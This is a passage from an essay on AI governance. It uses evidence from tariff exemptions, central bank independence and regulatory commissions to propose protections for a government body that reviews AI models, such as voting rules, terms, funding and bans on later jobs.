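Beginning in 2018, the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on most Chinese imports and let companies apply for exemptions, one product at a time. The Office of the US Trade Representative decided the applications on its own. Its published criteria were whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China.

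*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined whether political donations also mattered. Of 52,747 applications, it analysed 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete data. The office had approved 14.6 per cent of these. The paper measured donations in the 2016 election cycle by companies' political action committees, which collect money from employees and others and give it to candidates. Companies were unlikely to have made these donations to win exemptions, because they made them at least two years before the tariffs.

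An increase of one standard deviation in a company's giving to Republicans, relative to its size, raised its chance of receiving an exemption by 3.94 percentage points. The same increase in giving to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. These effects are large relative to the overall approval rate of about one in seven. Approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value. The published criteria had a much larger effect than donations, since products on a list of China's strategic industries were 67 points less likely to receive an exemption.

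The effects of donations remained after Fotak and colleagues accounted for how many people companies employed, their industries and their states, any of which might have given the government good reason to favor donors' applications. The effects also remained in a test focused on cases where companies had applied for the same product and received different answers. Lobbying appeared to help as well, but that result was no longer statistically significant in several of the tests.

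Donors could also have had better access to officials and explained their needs more clearly, which might account for the benefit of giving to Republicans but not for why giving to Democrats hurt a company's chances. The study therefore excludes most innocent explanations, but it cannot show that anyone made a deal, and donations may be a sign of other differences between companies. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers also note that their findings cover a single administration.

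The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs. It published the applications and invited comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 of these applications and found no relationship between political spending and approval. This suggests that oversight can prevent favouritism, but the comparison is imperfect because the department approved almost 89 per cent of the applications, so approvals were less scarce.

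Publicity alone may not be enough. Share prices rose less when a company with strong Republican ties won an exemption, which suggests investors already expected it to win. In Aceh, by contrast, the number of checkpoints fell by more than 25 per cent soon after Olken and Barron's early results became front-page news, although their estimate of the effect depends on the statistical method. Bad publicity may work better against local police than against a national government whose supporters approve of its actions.

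### Paramount's merger

The tariff study can show a pattern across thousands of decisions, but a single large case provides much less evidence. Paramount, the owner of CBS, needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. While the FCC was considering the merger, President Trump was suing CBS over how it had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. In early July 2025, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle the lawsuit, with most of the money going towards Trump's future presidential library. The FCC approved the merger on 24 July by two votes to one.

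The timing of Paramount's settlement is suspicious, but the public evidence doesn't rule out an innocent explanation. Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger, and companies often settle weak lawsuits to avoid the cost and distraction of a trial. ABC had agreed to pay about the same amount to settle another of Trump's lawsuits in December 2024. This gives the innocent explanation some support, because ABC's owner, Disney, had no comparable merger before the FCC. But Disney owned licensed television stations and had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the incoming president. If Paramount's payment did help secure approval, it cost the company only 0.2 per cent of the merger's value.

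Skydance also promised the FCC directly that it would appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS and would not have diversity programmes. The FCC cited these promises in its decision to approve the merger, but whether they were a proper subject for a merger review is disputed. The law requires the FCC to consider the public interest, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that the promises would help restore trust in the news. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the merger, saw them as government interference in a newsroom. Such disputes are very hard to settle under a standard as broad as "the public interest", and an AI reviewer with a similar standard could defend similar demands about what a model may say.

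### Nvidia's export licences

In Nvidia's case, both sides acknowledge that the government charged for permission. In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. It lifted the bar after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. Later that year it also allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers, for 25 per cent of the revenue.

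Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 per cent of the H200 proceeds, that Huang suggested 15, and that Trump then decided on 25 (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Huang was under oath (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). But he answered "I do not recall" 138 times, so he may have left things out (NPR, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026).

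The government had legitimate reasons to control these exports. It had restricted chip sales to China for several years because the chips have military uses, and it could reasonably decide that some sales to vetted customers were worth the risk. The fee also goes to the government, not to Trump or his campaign, so it is closer to a tax than to a bribe.

These reasons could justify allowing the sales, but they do not explain the fee. Giving the US government a quarter of the price does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. It is also hard to see why a percentage based on security would have changed in response to Huang's offer. The government therefore did not decide these licences on security grounds alone. But the evidence does not show that Nvidia was a victim of extortion, because the company had no clear right to sell the chips in China, and Huang called the opportunity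 "a big gift".

It is less clear whether the prospect of revenue affected how carefully officials reviewed each sale. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. He may have wanted the fees, or just been carrying out the president's policy. The fees had probably raised little by July 2026. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Kessler told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China. But by November, congressional files showed that the department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000.

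An AI reviewer that kept a share of the revenue from each model it approved would have a similar conflict of interest, which would give it a reason to approve dangerous models as well as safe ones. The fee has also created an expectation of similar fees on other chips. Lawmakers asked Huang what Nvidia would do if the government wanted the same 25 per cent for the more advanced Blackwell chips, which the government had not yet agreed to let China buy. He said the company would "of course comply".

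## Decide how much independence to seek: evidence from central banks

Officials cannot sell an approval they do not control. Many governments have applied this idea to interest rates, leaving them to central banks that ministers cannot simply instruct. Economists have studied the results for decades, so designers of AI model review can learn from central banks what independence achieves and how politicians get around it.

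### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott argued that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, a problem economists call time inconsistency. For example, a government benefits from promising low inflation. But once workers and companies have agreed wages based on that promise, the government can gain by breaking it, because unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment for a while. Workers and companies expect this, so they don't believe the promise.

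Barro and Gordon, in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, a 1983 paper, applied the argument to inflation. In a simple version of their model, the policymaker tries to keep this cost as low as possible:

cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b how much the policymaker gains from a surprise. By the time the policymaker acts, people have already formed their expectations, so it raises inflation until the extra harm, aπ, equals the extra gain, b. Inflation is then b/a. Suppose a is 1 and b is 5:

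| Cost to the policymaker | People expect 0 per cent | People expect 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| It delivers 0 per cent | 0 | 25 |
| It delivers 5 per cent | −12.5 (a gain) | 12.5 |

The policymaker does better by delivering 5 per cent inflation, whatever people expect. People know this and expect 5 per cent, so they are not surprised and the loss is 12.5. A promise that everyone believed would have reduced the loss to zero.

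Barro and Gordon found in a companion paper that fear of losing its reputation can make a policymaker behave better, though not as well as a binding rule would. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed another remedy, which was to give the job to someone who dislikes inflation unusually strongly. The president of Germany's Bundesbank describes this proposal in a speech (Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*). In the example, an official with an a of 5 would deliver inflation of only 1 per cent.

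A government that reviews AI models faces this problem in two ways. It promises to approve any model that meets the standard so that developers will invest in safe models, but after a developer has spent the money, an official can gain by asking for something extra. The government also promises to refuse models that fail, but refusing a finished model may mean losing jobs, exports or a lead over another country, so officials will be tempted to approve it. A developer who expects that has less reason to spend money on safety. Bank regulators know the second temptation well, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses the regulation of banks' soundness as one of its main examples of the problem.

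### The parts of legal independence

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws on 16 provisions, which fall into four groups:

- The governor's job counts for 20 per cent of the score. It covers the length of the term, who appoints and dismisses the governor, and whether the governor may hold another government post.
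- Control of policy counts for 15 per cent. It covers who sets policy, who wins a dispute with the government, and whether the bank helps to draw up the government's budget.
- The mandate counts for 15 per cent, and banks score more if the law puts stable prices above other goals.
- Limits on lending to the government count for the remaining 50 per cent.

The legal score leaves out the bank's own budget. Cukierman and colleagues used a separate questionnaire to ask about the budget and about who sets top officials' salaries, and they got usable answers for 23 countries.

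West Germany had the highest legal score in the 1980s, at 0.69 out of 1, and Poland had the lowest, at 0.10. To get full marks for the governor's term, a country had to set it at more than eight years. Few countries set terms that long. The Conversation's *Central banks face threats to their independence* reports that five years was the most common term at the end of 2023, although 41 countries gave their governors six or more.

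### What independence did to inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 mostly rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and less stable inflation. Political control seemed to bring no offsetting benefit, since it had little effect on growth or unemployment. The correlation between political control and inflation was almost perfect from 1955 to 1988, according to *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023), a policy note from the European finance research network SUERF.

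Cukierman and colleagues widened the comparison to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. In the 21 industrial countries, more legal independence again went with lower inflation. In the 51 developing countries, it made no measurable difference to inflation, even though their laws appeared to give central banks about as much independence on average. The researchers therefore also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. Argentina's governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and they lasted about 13 months on average. In developing countries, faster turnover went with much higher inflation.

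A central bank's legal independence can be a poor guide to its independence in practice, as Turkey and the United States show. Turkey scored 0.46 for legal independence in the 1980s and the United States 0.48, but Turkey changed the head of its central bank four times in the decade and the United States only once. Inflation averaged 41 per cent a year in Turkey and 5 per cent in the United States, on the paper's logarithmic scale.

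Turnover of central bank governors is an imperfect measure of independence, because an obedient governor may keep the job for years. High inflation can also get a governor fired. Cukierman and colleagues found that turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that inflation predicted turnover too, so each probably increases the other.

Their most useful result for a designer is that, in industrial countries, the limits on lending explained inflation about as well as the whole legal score did. The rules on the governor's job, control of policy and the mandate added nothing significant. This may be partly because governors in those countries rarely lost their jobs early, whatever the law said. But lending limits might also work better because they remove much of what a politician would want to request, while a rule against dismissal only makes it harder to punish a governor who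 refuses. The closest equivalent in model review is a ban on asking developers for anything unrelated to a model's risks.

Klomp and de Haan's *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010) pooled 59 studies and found a genuine effect of independence on inflation, despite significant publication bias (studies that found an effect were more likely to be published). SUERF stresses how hard it is to find that effect across all countries and periods. Both can be right if independence affects inflation only in some places.

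*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that central bank reform should help most in countries where politicians face moderate restraints. If courts, parliaments and voters already restrain politicians strongly, inflation is unlikely to get very high and reform has little to fix. If nothing restrains them, they ignore the reform. In 1995, Zimbabwe gave its central bank its own budget and a mandate to control inflation, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy.

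The data, from 52 countries, mostly fit this explanation. Among the 40 that had reformed their central banks, inflation fell by about 24 percentage points in those with a middling level of restraint, in the simplest comparison. That figure is based on a starting rate of 58 per cent, the sample's average, which a few cases of extreme inflation pushed far above the median of 8 per cent. Countries with strong restraints showed no effect. The results for countries with weak restraints were mixed, and the gap between them and the middle group was not always statistically significant. Reforms also tended to coincide with other measures against inflation, and in Bolivia and Chile inflation was already falling beforehand, so independence may explain only part of the fall.

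An independent AI reviewer may be more useful in the United States than one would expect in a country with generally strong restraints on officials. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June suggests that American officials face weaker restraints over AI than over most of what they do.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one tool turn to another. Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, and inflation fell while government spending rose. Ernesto Samper, who became president in 1994, was fighting off impeachment over drug money in his campaign. Earlier presidents had won support with cheap central bank credit. Samper couldn't, and several commentators thought he used government spending instead, including large pay rises for teachers and other public employees. Spending also tended to rise after reform across the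 middle group of countries, though this result is less robust than the one for inflation.

In model review, the other tool is a power that lets officials bypass the reviewer, such as export control. Making the reviewer independent but leaving that power as it is may only change which official a developer has to please.

### How politicians put pressure on independent banks

*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) uses country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about 10 per cent of the banks reportedly faced political pressure. Binder writes in a blog post that 39 per cent had faced it at least once since 2010, and that politicians wanted easier money in over 90 per cent of cases. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* points out that even banks with strong legal independence faced pressure. These figures probably understate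 the pressure, because they miss unreported private conversations.

Political pressure on central banks also depends on who is in power. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) found it about twice as common in countries with populist leaders. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which counts news articles over four decades, found that pressure in the United States has come in bursts around particular disputes. A few years without much pressure are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer's protections will hold.

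The best-documented case is President Richard Nixon's pressure on Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Burns was a friend who had worked for Nixon in the White House. At Burns's swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would independently conclude that the president's views were the right ones. By late 1971 Nixon wanted easier money before the 1972 election, and Burns wrote in his diary about "a stern letter from the President" demanding it.

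To measure the effects of such pressure, Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used White House schedules to count more than 800 contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton only six. A president may contact the Fed for innocent reasons, such as a recession, so Drechsel could not treat every contact as pressure. Drechsel instead used a statistical model to identify pressure from times when contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up, and assumed that pressure was the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971.

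Drechsel estimates that political pressure on the Federal Reserve half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade, with little sign of any gain in output or employment. The method assumes that pressure raises prices, so the price estimate is informative only about how large and lasting the rise is.

Whether Burns gave in is less certain. His diary never says so, and the economist Robert Hetzel has argued that Burns blamed inflation on causes such as union power, in which case he may have thought easy money was harmless. But the Fed's voting records offer some evidence that he did give in. Before Nixon's re-election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on its interest rate committee were for tighter money than Burns proposed. Afterwards, 12 of 17 were for easier money.

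Nixon influenced the Fed without changing the law or dismissing anyone. He chose a friend to chair it and called him often. Historians know this largely because the White House kept diaries and tapes and the Fed recorded its votes. A body reviewing AI models could deliberately keep similar records, logging every contact with politicians and publishing dissents within weeks, soon enough to help the developer concerned.

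Acemoglu and colleagues list Turkey among the countries where inflation fell sharply around the time of central bank reform, and it still scores well on formal independence. Yet *Central bank independence under pressure* (Olszyna-Marzys, 2025) recounts how President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan pressed the bank for years to cut interest rates ahead of his re-election, which fuelled inflation. Between July 2019 and March 2021 he dismissed three governors. The law may well have helped while presidents respected it, but it could not stop one who was prepared to keep replacing governors.

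### Does independence deserve the credit?

The American economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries do not adopt independent central banks at random. Banks and investors usually oppose inflation, and where they are powerful they may secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, a country that copied the law on independence without such supporters would gain little. The Congressional Research Service lists a similar criticism, that the studies may have identified the immediate cause of low inflation but missed the deeper one.

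Nagel replies that most studies designed to deal with this problem still find an effect, though often a smaller one. One found that in advanced economies, reform came before the fall in inflation. An economist at the European Central Bank reached a similar conclusion from reforms in 155 countries over half a century, after allowing for other influences. Crowdfund Insider republished his article as *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence*. Both men work for independent central banks, so they are hardly neutral. But Nagel accepts much of Posen's point. He considers broad public support one of three conditions for success, along with legal protection and leaders willing to resist pressure.

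Independence probably reduces inflation, but less than the early studies implied. Posen's argument is more worrying for AI review than for monetary policy, because developers are the best-organised interest group in model review and they want fast approval. The people and companies a dangerous model would hurt have reason to defend the reviewer, but most do not know they are at risk until the harm happens. Banks may be an exception, because they already fear AI-assisted hacking.

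### Where the comparison with interest rates fails

An interest rate applies to everyone, so a central bank has little to offer a single company when it sets rates. But a model reviewer decides what happens to one named company, which may have billions at stake.

Central banks are also much easier to judge than reviewers of AI models. Governments publish inflation figures every month, and Acemoglu and colleagues chose to study central banks partly because their target is so clear. Nobody can prove that a model the reviewer stopped would have caused a disaster, but a developer whose safe model was wrongly delayed can estimate how much money it lost. A good reviewer will therefore find it hard to earn the reputation that protects a successful central banker. A reviewer could partly make up for this by publishing predictions of how people will misuse each approved model and later comparing them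 with what happened.

Investors notice quickly when politicians attack a central bank. Nagel describes research by two Bundesbank economists on President Trump's attacks on the Fed since 2025. When pressure rose, American share prices and the dollar fell and gold became more expensive. The market reaction did not stop Trump from trying to dismiss a Fed governor, which led to the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Cook*, but it made the attacks financially costly. No market would react this way if an official pressured an AI reviewer, and shares in a rival of the company under review might even rise.

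The direction of political pressure also differs. Politicians almost always want easier money, so Rogoff could recommend a strict central banker. In model review, some politicians will want a dangerous model approved, and others will want a safe one held up until the developer does them a favour. A strict reviewer helps with the first problem but may worsen the second, because corrupt delays are harder to notice when long delays are normal.

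### Bank supervisors are a closer match

Governments also license banks, inspect them and close the ones that fail. A bank supervisor resembles an AI reviewer more than an interest rate committee does, because it makes decisions about individual companies, relies heavily on confidential information and gets little credit for preventing a crisis.

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or remove its licence before an election than after one, even after Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of the economy and of each bank. If a popular AI model failed its tests before an election, officials would similarly face the second temptation in model review, which is to delay because the harm from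 acting comes before the vote and the harm from waiting comes later.

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) examined American banks around the 2008 financial crisis and found that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to take severe enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Each extra year of lobbying experience reduced the chance by a further 11.4 per cent, according to Lambert's summary for the Cato Institute.

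Lambert concludes that capture explains this better than the innocent alternative, but cannot entirely rule the alternative out. Lobbyists may give regulators useful information, and well-run banks may have more good news to pass on. If so, the banks that lobbied should have been safer, but their risk of default was 12 per cent higher than other banks', and their return on assets was almost 50 per cent lower. Connections also seem to have helped banks after the crisis. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* found that politically active banks were more likely to get government rescue money, and got more of it, and sooner.

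In Lambert's study, regulators were lenient towards banks that lobbied, whichever agency was in charge. These agencies included the Federal Reserve, which is unusually well protected from politicians. Since that protection did not prevent leniency, an AI reviewer would need separate protection from developers.

These studies provide much more evidence about leniency than about extortion. They show politicians asking for easier money and regulators sparing weak banks, but they don't show officials threatening a sound bank to get a favour. Evidence on extortion has to come from other research, such as the work on tariff exemptions and Indonesian checkpoints. Independence should still make extortion harder, because a minister who cannot order a delay cannot credibly threaten one. But a reviewer's own staff could also threaten a delay, and independence would make them harder to remove.

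### Which protections to copy

| Central bank protection | Evidence for it | How to adapt it for model review |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or limit on lending to the government | The strongest part of the law in rich countries | Forbid conditions, fees and favours unrelated to a model's risks |
| Long fixed term | Fast turnover went with high inflation in poorer countries, but the legal term had little effect on actual turnover | Publish how long each reviewer serves and why any leaves early |
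| Limits on dismissal | No separate effect in rich countries, and Turkey shows how they can fail | Use them only with courts that will enforce them |
| Narrow mandate | No separate effect on inflation | Name the dangers to test for, since no single number can serve as a target |
| Control of its own budget | Little direct evidence | Protect the money from developers as well as ministers |
| Records of votes and contacts | They exposed Nixon's pressure, though only decades later | Publish them quickly, and include contacts with companies |

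Full independence would be a mistake even if a country could achieve it. How much risk the public should accept from AI is a political question, and no reviewer has the kind of public agreement that central banks have on inflation. Economists distinguish between choosing a goal and choosing how to reach it, and many governments set their central bank's goal but let the bank set the interest rate. A government could likewise decide which dangers matter and what level of risk is too high, and let the reviewer decide whether a particular model exceeds that level. Ministers who thought the reviewer too strict or too lenient would have to change the standard publicly and for every developer, which would make it much harder to sell an exception to one developer or punish another.

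## Choose the members, votes and funding: evidence from regulatory commissions

A reviewer needs people to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and money to pay for the tests. Politicians and developers can try to influence the reviewer through either. Governments also had to choose how to appoint members and provide funding when they set up independent agencies, many of them in the 1990s, to regulate telephone networks, energy, medicines and stock markets. Researchers have since compared how those agencies behave, but mostly on prices, investment and penalties, and hardly at all on safety.

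### How much legal independence achieves

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, compared 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They scored each regulator's formal independence under the law and used the careers of 321 chief executives to estimate its independence in practice. As in the central bank studies, frequent changes of chief executive lowered the estimate, as did departures within six months of a change of government.

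Regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. The strength of a country's rule of law mattered about twice as much. After Greece's 2004 election, for example, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator. Hanretty and Koop calculate that Greece could have made this regulator as independent as Germany's only by becoming as law-abiding as Norway and giving the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample.

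Even this modest effect depends on how the analysis is done. Hanretty and Koop found almost no correlation (0.03) between formal and actual independence until they controlled for other differences, such as the rule of law and the number of parties whose agreement a government needs. The effect was also no longer statistically significant when they counted departures within nine or twelve months of a new government instead of six. But even a small gain is worth having, because a legislature can rewrite a statute much more easily than it can change a country's respect for law.

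Regulators' decisions provide better evidence. Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied the price that new telephone companies paid to connect calls to the old national network in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. Many governments still owned part of the old company, so they gained from a high price while their regulators were supposed to keep it fair. Where regulators had an average level of independence, a fully state-owned company received 0.464 eurocents a minute more than a private one, compared with an average price of 1.07 eurocents. Each extra legal safeguard, out of a list of 12, cut that advantage by 0.199 eurocents, so two more would nearly have removed it. Where the state owned no shares, the safeguards made little difference, as one would expect if they worked by blocking the government's influence.

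The 12 safeguards included several members, fixed terms and income from fees. Edwards and Waverman weighted them equally, and some usually occurred together (the correlation between several members and fixed terms was 0.75), so the result supports the whole set more than any single safeguard. An earlier study of the same prices found no benefit from independence, but it had only 15 observations. A government that owned shares in one AI developer, or relied on it for military work, would have a similar reason to pressure the reviewer.

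Independence also seems to encourage investment. *Independent Agencies, Political Interference and Firm Investment* (Cambini and Rondi, 2017) followed large European utilities from 1994 to 2004. Investment averaged about 11 per cent of a company's capital a year, and an independent regulator raised it by between 1.2 and 3.3 percentage points. The gain was smaller the further right the government was, falling to about half a point under a government of average political orientation and becoming a loss under the most right-wing ones. Cambini and Rondi think governments that disliked regulation clashed with the agencies, and that companies invested less because they could no longer predict the rules. That is plausible, but they inferred the interference from the pattern of investment and did not observe it.

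Guidi (2015), in *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement*, found no correlation between the independence of national competition agencies and either foreign investment or inflation. This is a useful warning but not a strong objection, because a competition agency affects a country's inflation much less than an energy regulator affects a power company's plans.

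### One head or several

A review body with a single head can decide quickly, and the public knows whom to blame for a bad decision. But an official who wants a favour has only one person to threaten, and a developer has only one to win over. Whether extra members help depends on how many votes it takes to block a model.

Suppose three members vote on each model and blocking takes two votes. When officials press them to block a safe model, each wrongly votes to block with probability 0.1. When a model is dangerous, each rightly votes to block with probability 0.9. If the members decide independently, exactly two will give in to the pressure 2.7 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three will 0.1 per cent of the time, so they will block 2.8 per cent of the safe models that officials press them to block.

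| Who can block | Safe models wrongly blocked | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| A single head | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of three members | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of the three members to vote for a block would stop fewer safe models and let through fewer dangerous ones than leaving the decision to a single head. The other two rules each have a serious weakness. Suppose there are 95 safe models and five dangerous ones, and officials press for a block on every safe one. If any one member could block a model, the reviewer would wrongly stop about 26 safe models. If all three had to agree, it would wrongly stop almost none, but on average it would let through more than one of the five dangerous models.

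A government that thought failing to block a single dangerous model could kill thousands of people might still want to let any one member block a release. But each member could then extort developers by threatening delay, much like the officers at separate checkpoints in Aceh. A compromise would be to let any one member order a short extra test but require two votes to block a release.

All this assumes that members give in independently of one another. But an official could threaten the whole organisation's budget, so that the three members either all give in or all hold out. If the chance that they give in is still 0.1, wrongful blocks occur 10 per cent of the time under every voting rule, as with a single head. If half of each member's risk comes from shared pressure and half from separate pressure, wrongful blocks occur 5.8 per cent of the time under the two-vote rule, about twice the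 original figure.

Under strong pressure, a majority of a three-member commission can be more likely to give in than a single head. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of giving in, at least two of the three members will do so 64.8 per cent of the time.

Members can also share a mistake. If all three rely on the same test report, and the tests miss a dangerous ability one time in ten, they will catch at most 90 per cent of dangerous models however they vote. Extra members help most when they have different sources of advice and were appointed by different people. Each could have a small budget to commission a test from an outside laboratory, and could record a provisional vote before hearing the others. The reviewer would still need one director to run the staff and the testing, rather than having three people manage every experiment.

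### Terms, renewals and empty seats

In most of the political departures that Hanretty and Koop describe, European governments waited for a regulator's term to end and then declined to reappoint them, rather than take the more visible step of dismissing them. Britain's Labour government did this to the head of the Office of Fair Trading, the competition regulator. Some observers told the Financial Times that the real reason was that he had refused politically inspired demands to investigate industries where there was no evidence of wrongdoing. Others thought he was not up to the job. In Portugal, the head of the competition authority lost his post after quarrelling with ministers about his pursuit of former state-owned utilities.

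A single nonrenewable term removes this threat, but every member will need another job afterwards, which developers can offer.

Staggered terms are meant to stop one government from choosing all the members, but they often still let it choose most of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, has five members with five-year terms, one of which ends each year. A president can fill four of the five seats in one four-year term. With ten-year terms, one ending every two years, a president could fill only two.

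The drawback of such long terms is that members' knowledge of AI goes out of date. A member appointed in late 2016 would have taken office before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Technical advisers on shorter contracts could partly make up for this.

In the voting example, if one of the three seats is vacant and a block still takes two votes, both remaining members have to agree, and the share of dangerous models caught falls from 97.2 to 81 per cent. A government that wanted lenient reviews could leave the seat empty. Filling it with someone who votes as told is worse, because the government can also use that vote against a safe model. Only one of the other two members then has to give in, so wrongful blocks rise from 2.8 to 19 per cent. SEC commissioners may stay for up to 18 months after their terms end if nobody has replaced them, and a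 model reviewer could have a similar rule. That rule would not help after a dismissal, so the law could name substitutes in advance for that case.

### Party balance

No more than three of the SEC's five commissioners may belong to the same party. Rules like this guarantee that some commissioners have a reason to object. At the FCC, for example, the one dissenting commissioner publicly objected to the conditions on Paramount's merger. But the majority can outvote the minority every time, and the SEC's record suggests that limiting each party's seats does not produce even-handed treatment.

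*Partisan Regulatory Actions* describes a study by Pandey and colleagues of more than 2,200 SEC investigations between 2001 and 2021. They inferred each company's party leaning from its chief executive's personal donations. Companies that leaned away from the commission's majority were up to one percentage point more likely to face an investigation, a risk about 16 per cent higher than average. These companies were no more likely to end up in a published accounting case, but those that did paid larger penalties. Because the majority changes over time, the same company can be favoured in some years and not in others, which makes it harder to explain the pattern by lasting differences between companies.

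The bias was at least as strong among career staff as among the commissioners. Staff open and run the investigations, and lawyers in offices that brought more partisan cases were more likely to be promoted. Protecting only a reviewer's leaders would therefore not be enough. The reviewer could also assign models to test teams at random and have someone outside the team decide promotions.

Pandey takes some comfort from the finding on published cases, because it suggests that commissioners do not want to look biased in public. That reluctance would help an AI developer much less. An investigation that ends in nothing costs a listed company some legal fees, but extra questions about a model can make a developer miss its launch date. The reviewer would therefore need to publish its verdicts, how many questions it asked each developer and how long each review took.

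Party balance also depends on the parties disagreeing about the subject. Groups from the left and right jointly asked the White House to publish its AI framework, so a Democrat and a Republican might well agree about a model while both wanting to please the same developer. Dividing the appointments among institutions such as the president, the legislature and a scientific academy might bring in more varied views without labelling anyone a partisan.

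### Qualifications and later jobs

The more discretion a reviewer has, the more its members' judgment matters. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes that Britain create a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. Principles suit a technology that changes quickly, but a member can stretch a broad principle much further than a detailed rule.

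Requiring technical qualifications makes it harder to appoint unqualified people for their loyalty, but it also limits the pool largely to people who have worked for a developer or would like to. If every former employee of a large laboratory were ineligible, as Collin Burns apparently was at CAISI, few people who understand frontier models would be left. It seems better to admit them, make them sell their shares and keep them out of decisions about their former employer. Current employees of rival developers raise a different problem, because they would be judging their employer's competitor.

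One simple rule is to forbid members to hold any other government post. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, applied a statistical model to 175 agencies worldwide to find which legal provisions best indicate an independent regulator. In the weights they later applied to Europe, a ban on the head's holding other public offices scored 1.52, the highest of any provision, while the length of the head's term scored only 0.55. A high weight means that a provision tends to appear in laws that are protective overall, so it does not show that the provision works.

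The evidence on jobs officials take after leaving a commission is more direct. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that companies with long-standing political connections through donations and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did. Spending on lobbyists who had once worked at the SEC reduced the chance of enforcement and the penalties more than other lobbying did. Former officials may know whom to call, or they may understand the rules better.

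*Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) disputes the usual reading of such findings. It found that the SEC's routine reviews of company reports were more frequent for connected companies, covered more issues and involved more senior staff. If the SEC were protecting these companies, one would expect less scrutiny. Both sets of findings could be true. Close early scrutiny may prevent offences that would have needed enforcement later, or staff may ask connected companies more questions but hesitate to punish them. A reviewer of AI models could similarly appear thorough by running many tests on a favoured developer's model, then excuse the results.

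Correia's evidence supports a ban on lobbying former colleagues more clearly than a ban on working for any developer. A total ban of several years would put off many good engineers, who could earn far more elsewhere. The review body could instead pay departing staff for a year in which they may not work for any company they reviewed, and ban them from lobbying the body itself for much longer. The limits should also cover rewards from politicians. Pandey and colleagues found that commissioners who presided over more partisan enforcement went on to more senior positions in both government and business.

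### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may be the closest American equivalent to an AI reviewer with blocking power, because nobody can build or run a commercial reactor without its licence. By law it has most of the protections described above, with five members, staggered terms and a limit on how many members may come from one party.

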